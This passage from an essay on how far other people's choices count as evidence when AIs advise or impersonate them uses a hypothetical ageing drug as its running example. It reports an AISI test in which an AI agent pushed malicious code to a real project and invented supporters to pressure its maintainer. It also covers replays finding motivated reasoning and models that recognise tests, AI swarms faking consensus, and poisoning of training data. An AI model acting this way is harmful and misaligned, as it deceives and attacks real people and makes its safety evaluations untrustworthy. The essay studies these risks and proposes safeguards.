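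The likelihood ratio is 85/65, or 1.31, compared with 2.33 for a genuine person. Carla needs about three such reports to match one genuine choice. As the share of fakes rises, she needs many more:

| Share of accounts that are fake | Likelihood ratio of one reported adoption | Reports needed to match one genuine adopter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.33 | 1 |
| 50% | 1.31 | about 3 |
| 90% | 1.04 | about 20 |
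| 99% | 1.004 | about 210 |

A report of someone refusing the drug remains just as strong as evidence in all of these cases, because the fake people never refuse it. Carla can therefore rely on reports of refusal until somebody fakes those as well.

Knowing that half the accounts are fake doesn't protect her for long. It raises the number of reports in a row needed to outweigh her own unfavourable impression from two to four, but an AI that can create two accounts can probably create four. She also has to know the share of fakes, which the AI controls unless something like an identity check limits it. If 85% of accounts report taking the drug, it could be that the drug works and half the accounts are fake, or that the drug doesn't work and 79% are fake. Looking at a million accounts instead of a hundred wouldn't help her tell which is true.

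An AI that decides what people see can mislead them without inventing anyone. In a group of a hundred real people who follow their own impressions, about 70 will take the drug if it works and about 30 if it doesn't. In either case, an assistant promoting the drug could find ten satisfied users to show the reader. Their choices and reasons would be genuine, but worthless as evidence because the assistant selected them. If the reader mistook them for ten people chosen at random, she would be more than 99.9% sure that the drug worked.

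### The maintainer who refused

In July 2026, an AI invented people to win support for something it had made. This happened during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, AI agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI had given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks because it wanted to measure everything the models could do.

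In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the test. It then created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer spotted the problem and refused.

AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that the Mythos 5 actions came from nine of its 43 runs. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

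The test conditions explain some of this. In several runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to think it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. The software developer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no cyber safeguards attacked real targets. But AISI points out that agents also did this in some runs when they had the instructions they needed, and that nobody had told them to deceive anyone. Anthropic called the episode "a serious failure of alignment", according to *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026).

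The maintainer's refusal is some evidence that invented supporters have less influence than the cascade model implies. But the maintainer could inspect the code, whereas the reader can't inspect the drug's effect on ageing, so she would have to rely much more on its apparent supporters. AISI also says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases, because it depended on people staying alert.

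#### What the replays found

In October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI published a follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), in which they replayed the incident in simulation so that the models could not affect anyone real. They restarted the task just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 attacked in every run they observed. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

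Yet when the researchers asked Mythos 5 directly about the same situation, it often said that an attack would harm a real person, so its answers were a poor guide to what it would do. When they asked whether the maintainer was real, it gave more bad arguments than the other models did, and all of the clearly bad ones supported the convenient conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers suspect that this was motivated reasoning, which had more to do with finishing the task than with wanting to do harm.

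They then tested eight models on 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried in 32%. The GPT-6 Astra figure is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs the model wrote in its reasoning that the results it was seeing were fabricated. The rates for the other models ranged from 0% to 8%. Three of these were Anthropic models released after Mythos 5, and each tried in at most 1% of runs.

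The newer Anthropic models appeared to behave much better, but they were also much more likely to suspect that the researchers were testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the apparent improvement came from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test. If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, its good test record would not show how it behaves at other times.

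### Synthetic consensus

The agent in AISI's test was trying to influence one person. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, consider what many agents could do together. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, work towards shared goals, adapt to how people respond and need little human supervision. Such agents could join different online communities and express the same view in each community's own style. People who saw the view in several places might think that most of society agreed with it, an impression Schroeder and colleagues call a synthetic consensus.

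Older networks of fake accounts tended to repeat the same messages at the same times, so software can catch them by looking for accounts that behave too similarly to be independent. A swarm of AI-run accounts can vary its wording and timing, which makes the accounts look more independent than real people who judged for themselves but read the same newspaper. Someone who has learned to discount obvious repetition could then give the swarm more weight than a genuine crowd.

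Schroeder and colleagues present most of these harms as possibilities that depend on how platforms and governments respond. Past campaigns give some reason to doubt them. During Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think AI could remove the cost and speed limits that held back human-run campaigns. But if the main problem was that the content reached so few people, producing more of it cheaply wouldn't be enough. The AI agents would also have to get into communities that the earlier accounts never reached.

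A swarm could also influence other AIs. The "Pravda" network, a pro-Kremlin operation, has copied articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. Schroeder and colleagues think the network is aimed mainly at the software that collects training text for language models. Fake enthusiasm for the ageing drug could reach other AIs the same way. If a reader distrusted her usual AI and asked a rival, she might then get the same answer, even if the rival was honest and the two AIs had never cooperated.

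Exposing a swarm would not fully repair the damage, because people who learn that many accounts are fake may also stop believing real ones. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some attackers would welcome this. If someone persuades the reader that half of all accounts are fakes that always report refusing the drug, a genuine refusal will move her log-odds by only 0.27 instead of 0.85. A toxicologist who warned her about liver damage would also have trouble convincing her that he was real.

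Readers and ranking algorithms might then fall back on follower counts, verification badges and existing fame as signs of trustworthiness. Readers would see more of what celebrities and politicians do about the drug and less of what everyone else does. A famous person is harder to invent than an anonymous account, but may have got the idea of taking the drug from the same AI.

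## What would make other people's choices better evidence?

People's choices are often weak evidence because people hear the AI, or see each other's choices, before choosing. One remedy is to have some of them commit to a view first. In 2002 the economist Daniel Sgroi studied a version of this in which a few early "guinea pigs" choose without seeing anyone else's choice, and everyone after them sees all the guinea pigs' choices.

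Suppose ten guinea pigs decide whether to take the ageing drug, each following a private impression that is right 70% of the time. Everyone else then chooses in turn, as in the cascade model without an AI. The chance of a wrong cascade falls from 15.5% to 6.3%, or to 2.2% with twenty guinea pigs. Because the guinea pigs can't learn from each other, ten of them make about one more mistake in total than they would have made by choosing in turn, but the next dozen or so people together make about one fewer.

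Guinea pigs help even more when there is an AI. Under the Gateway condition, everyone who hears an AI that is right 85% of the time follows it, so the crowd is also right 85% of the time. Suppose ten people publish their impressions before anyone hears the AI. If seven or more of them disagree with its answer, a crowd that reasons correctly will overrule it. If exactly six disagree, the evidence almost balances, so later choices reveal people's impressions again. Overall, the crowd corrects about 77% of the AI's wrong answers and rejects fewer than 2% of its right ones, which makes the crowd right about 95% of the time.

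A published impression is only a statement. A researcher could get closer to a revealed choice by asking people to order the drug or turn it down before the AI's answer comes out. Either kind of evidence has to be collected early, because asking people later what they used to think is a poor substitute once they know what the AI recommended. Even views collected early may not be independent. If all ten people read the same article about mice, they may make the same mistake.

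### Giving people different advice

Lu and colleagues simulated another remedy, in which each of 60 people gets a separate AI answer instead of the same one. If two AIs are each right 85% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, they are both wrong in 3% of the cases where they agree.

In one simulation, 60% of the crowd gave the AI too little weight and 40% gave it too much. When everyone shared an AI that was right 85% of the time, the crowd was also right 85% of the time. When people got separate answers of the same quality, the crowd was right 99% of the time. With an AI that was right only 60% of the time, separate answers raised the crowd's accuracy from 77% to 88%. People who trust their own AI too much can be useful here because they keep acting on its answer when the crowd disagrees, so their choices reveal that answer.

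These results depend on the AIs making unrelated mistakes. Copies of one model have learned the same errors, so a thousand people who consult them may all get the same answer in different wordings. Models from different companies can share errors too. Suppose each AI is wrong 15% of the time, and two-thirds of those errors come from a misleading study that all of them learned from. When two of them agree, they are wrong about 11% of the time, compared with 3% if their errors were unrelated. The crowd will be wrong at least 10% of the time, however many of these AIs people consult.

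Lu and colleagues also tried calling in an expert when a crowd is slow to agree. People disagree more with a wrong AI answer, so a cascade usually takes longer to form, but the difference is small. In the crowd that treats the AI as a weak hint, an average of 1.6 people reveal their impressions before a cascade starts if the AI is right, and 2.2 if it is wrong.

The expert would therefore have to come in early. If the crowd called the expert as soon as the first person disagreed with the AI, it would catch 70% of the AI's mistakes, about the best result in the simulations. It would also call the expert for 30% of the AI's correct answers. When people trust the AI too much, they agree at once and nobody calls the expert. In the mixed crowd with the stronger AI, the expert came in only 13% of the time, and the crowd was still wrong in 69% of the cases where the AI was wrong. Reviewing a random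 sample of the claims that everyone accepts immediately might work better.

The simulated expert is also always right. Nobody can be that reliable about the ageing drug, at least on whether it slows ageing.

### Showing who has checked

People who see others checking an AI's answers may copy the checking instead of the trust. Biswas compared three remedies in the simulation of people who accept AI answers unchecked because their neighbours do. Each test began with a poor AI, hard tasks and a crowd that had almost stopped checking. The last column shows how much worse people's choices were, on average, than the best available to them.

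| Change | Decisions in which people checked the AI | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 0.22 |
| People see which neighbours check | 100% | 0.07 |
| Unchecked use by neighbours has 40% less influence | 17% | 0.20 |
| Checking takes a quarter of the effort | 12% | 0.24 |

Making checking easier had the smallest effect because people were still influenced by what their neighbours did. But the comparison is tilted towards visible checking, because Biswas made its influence per neighbour more than three times as strong as that of unchecked use. Having half of one's neighbours accept answers unchecked multiplied the odds of doing the same, rather than checking, by about 4.5, while having half of them visibly check multiplied the odds of checking by about 150. When visible checking had a weaker influence, the recovery was only partial.

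A website for users of the drug could apply the idea by showing how many of them had read the safety data, but not how many take the drug. Some would probably click through the data without reading it, though, and an onlooker learns from a person's check only if it could have changed that person's decision.

### Saying whom you are following

Users of the drug could also say that they are relying on someone else. *The problem of graceful deference* argues that people can keep deferring without all making the same mistake, as long as they say that they are deferring. One of its examples is the belief, common among people who work on the dangers of AI, that human-level AI will arrive within a decade. If people who are deferring to Alice and Bob on this said so, a critic could argue with Alice and Bob instead of with a vague consensus, and could find out whether they really believe it.

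Suppose 60 of 100 users say they followed the AI, 30 say they followed a well-known doctor, and 10 say they judged for themselves. The reader then has 12 sources to weigh: the AI, the doctor, and the 10 users who judged for themselves. If the doctor also followed the AI, the reader has 11.

People may not want to admit that they deferred to others. The essay describes people who oppose genetic engineering mainly because others do, but who feel they ought to have their own reasons and so make some up. An admission of deference is therefore fairly believable, since it doesn't make the speaker look good. "I looked into it myself" is a more flattering answer, so the reader should ask what the person looked at.

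### Checking that the users are real

Even an imperfect identity check helps protect against invented users. In the earlier example, where half the accounts were fake, a report of taking the drug had a likelihood ratio of only 1.31. If fakes make up 5% of the accounts that pass the check, the ratio rises to 2.13, close to the 2.33 for a genuine person.

A passport shows that someone exists, but not that they take the drug, chose it without being paid, or want the same things as the reader. Pharmacy records could confirm that someone bought the pills, but not that they swallowed them. Neither kind of document can show that the buyer judged independently. Stricter checks would also give a dishonest AI more reason to persuade or pay real people.

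### Paying people to test the claim

Someone who tests the drug in public can give others much better evidence than someone who only takes it. But a person who has already decided to take it has little reason to pay for a test. A sponsor could offer a bounty to anyone who proves the drug works. *Verification and the Risk of a Wrong Cascade* (Cheredina and Lukyanov, 2025) found that a larger bounty can make both proof and a wrong cascade more likely.

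In the model, people choose in turn, and each can first pay for a public test of the drug. If the drug works, a test proves it half the time in the paper's examples. If the drug doesn't work, every test fails. Everyone sees who ran a test, the result and what the tester then chose. Only a tester whose test succeeds collects the bounty.

In one example, people's impressions are right 75% of the time, and anyone whose evidence is exactly balanced takes the drug. A failed test can then turn people away from a drug that works:

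1. The first person has a favourable impression. Without tests, she would simply take the drug, and everyone after her would copy her. That would be a correct cascade.
2. With the bounty on offer, she runs a test. She would take the drug whatever the result, but she thinks she has a 37.5% chance of collecting the bounty, which is enough to cover the cost. Others infer that her impression was favourable, so they think the drug has a 75% chance of working.
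3. The test fails. A failure is twice as probable if the drug is useless, so their belief drops to 60%.
4. The next two people both have unfavourable impressions. They decline, and the belief falls to 33% and then to 14%. Everyone after them declines too.

If the drug works, testing raises the chance that the crowd abandons it from 7.7% to about 14%. But if the drug doesn't work, testing lowers the chance that the crowd settles on taking it from 31% to zero, because whenever people are about to settle on it, the next person with a favourable impression runs a test, which fails. If the drug is as likely to work as not, testing lowers the chance that the crowd's final choice is wrong from 19% to about 7%.

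A second example shows what happens when the sponsor doubles the bounty. Impressions are now right two-thirds of the time, and tests are cheaper.

| Outcome | Smaller bounty | Double the bounty |
|---|---|---|
| The drug works and someone proves it | 44.4% | 87.5% |
| The drug works and everyone takes it without proof | 44.4% | 0% |
| The drug works but everyone declines it | 11.1% | 12.5% |
| The drug doesn't work but everyone takes it | 11.1% | 0% |

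The first three rows give probabilities for a drug that works, and the last row for one that doesn't. With the smaller bounty, testing stops once the first two people have revealed favourable impressions, because the possible payment no longer covers the cost. With double the bounty, the next person with a favourable impression still runs a test. Testing from that point usually ends in proof, but one time in 32 it leads everyone to abandon a drug that works.

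Some rewards shrink as a result becomes less surprising, such as Cheredina and Lukyanov's example of the credit a researcher gets for an unexpected finding. If the larger bounty falls as people become more confident, they again stop testing early, and the crowd settles on a useless drug 11% of the time.

The model favors testing by assuming that nobody can hide a failed test and that a success is conclusive. If a useless drug could sometimes pass and the sponsor paid for every pass, testing might never end.

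No quick test can prove that the ageing drug works, so a sponsor might do better to offer the bounty for proof that it causes harm. But if researchers then look for liver damage and don't find any, more people could take the drug, even if it does damage the liver.

### Looking for contradictions

The reader can also test the AI's claim herself. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) suggests looking for contradictions, which can expose mistakes even when nobody knows the right answer. For example, if a chess program plays better than any human, nobody can say for certain whether its evaluation of a position is correct. But if it gives opposite evaluations of two equivalent positions, at least one must be wrong. The study found such contradictions in a chess engine. It also found that GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, forecast that some sports records would alternately improve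 and worsen, although a record can only improve.

The reader could check whether the AI's answers are consistent without knowing any biology. She could ask how likely the drug is to add at least two years to her life and, in a separate conversation, how likely it is to add at least five. The second probability can't be higher than the first. She could also ask the same question once in a hopeful tone and once in a doubtful one, and compare the answers.

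She learns more from finding a contradiction than from finding none. Suppose the AI passes her tests 90% of the time when its recommendation is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong. A pass raises her belief that the drug works from 85% to 89%, while a failure lowers it to 59%. A capable AI that wanted to mislead her would probably keep its answers consistent, so a pass from a very capable system may be even weaker evidence.

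### The proof that anyone can rerun

Mathematics allows a much stronger check. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and there was no version for people to read. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

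Even a valid formal proof may prove something other than the advertised claim. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena blog, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number. The post also discusses 290 mathematical results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026. In about 38 cases, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did.

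The post lists four things to establish before trusting such a proof. A day after Alpöge's release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that his proof met them all:

1. The formal statement is correct. It comes from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and experts had already examined it carefully.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people reported that it did, and they all obtained the same file.
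3. The code proves that exact statement. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Several checking programs accepted it, including some that outsiders had written in other programming languages.

Most people who now believe the Riemann hypothesis have done none of this and rely on the Lean community's acceptance. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman says in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), an essay on the site Proofs and Prompts, that he believes results verified in Lean, but that this is "basically an appeal to authority".

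But these people's acceptance is far better evidence than a hundred people taking a pill. They ran tests that a faulty proof would very probably have failed, and anyone who found a fault could have shown it to the others. They also used different checking programs, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in the rest. This matters because AI models have become good at finding such bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in bug discoveries in 2026, which led some people to worry that an AI might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner has not seen one do so unless someone asked it to. The Lean community responded by encouraging more checkers, and there are now 36. Breitner also wrote one that comes with a formal proof of its reliability.

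Some of the checks involved the same AI as the proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, and Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, both report using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to run them. Claude Code ran ordinary checking programs. Asking Claude for its opinion instead would have been a serious weakness. Both mathematicians also published what others need to repeat the work without Claude Code. Sutherland's fastest check takes less than four minutes on a large computer with about 50 gigabytes of memory.

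Rerunning the check became easier still on 25 November, when Anthropic researchers posted a version of about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein checked it and found no errors. According to Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, a computer with 12 cores and 24 gigabytes of memory can build it in one to two hours if it already has a compiled copy of Mathlib. A sceptic with a good desktop computer can therefore rerun the check instead of relying on the community.

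Rerunning the Lean check shows that the theorem is true but doesn't explain why. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, draws this distinction and cites a prediction in Quanta Magazine that mathematicians would probably accept the proof before anyone understood it. The claim about the ageing drug can't be accepted even in this way, because Lean could check the arithmetic in a trial report but not whether the mice really lived longer.

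### Auditing a hundred users

Suppose the reader finds a hundred people who take the drug and asks when each of them formed a view of it. Ninety formed theirs after hearing the AI's recommendation. The other ten had recorded their impressions before hearing it, seven favourable and three unfavourable. All ten started taking the drug once they heard the recommendation.

She starts at even odds. The seven favourable and three unfavourable impressions leave a net four in favour, which add 3.39 in total (about 0.85 each). The AI's answer adds 1.73. The ninety people who heard that answer before deciding add nothing, because they followed it and she has already counted it. Her total is 5.12, a probability of about 99%. If she doesn't trust the AI at all and leaves out its answer, the ten early impressions still give her about 97%.

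Suppose the ten had split the other way, with four favourable and six unfavourable. The balance of two against the drug subtracts 1.69, which almost cancels the AI's 1.73 and leaves her belief at 51%. Without the AI, it would be 16%. All hundred people take the drug whichever way the ten split, so she couldn't tell the two splits apart by counting users.

The answer also depends on her other assumptions. The table changes one of them at a time:

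| Assumption | 7 to 3, with the AI | 7 to 3, without it | 4 to 6, with the AI | 4 to 6, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 99% | 97% | 51% | 16% |
| 10% chance that the AI would recommend the drug whether or not it works | 99% | 97% | 40% | 16% |
| She starts by thinking that one such drug in five works | 98% | 88% | 21% | 4% |
| The ten impressions overlap, with a correlation of 0.3 | 93% | 71% | 78% | 39% |

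The last row is a rough estimate that treats the ten people as 2.7 independent ones. Overlap also makes their disagreement with the AI less convincing, which is why her belief rises when they split 4 to 6.

She should also ask how the ten got into her sample. If thirty people had recorded an impression and twenty of them never took the drug, she would miss most of the doubters by looking only at users. She needs the views of everyone who recorded an impression.

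If the early impressions split 4 to 6 and she is still at 51%, one more person who judged the drug independently before hearing the AI would move her to 71% or 31%, depending on what they concluded. Ninety more people who had followed the AI would leave her at 51%.
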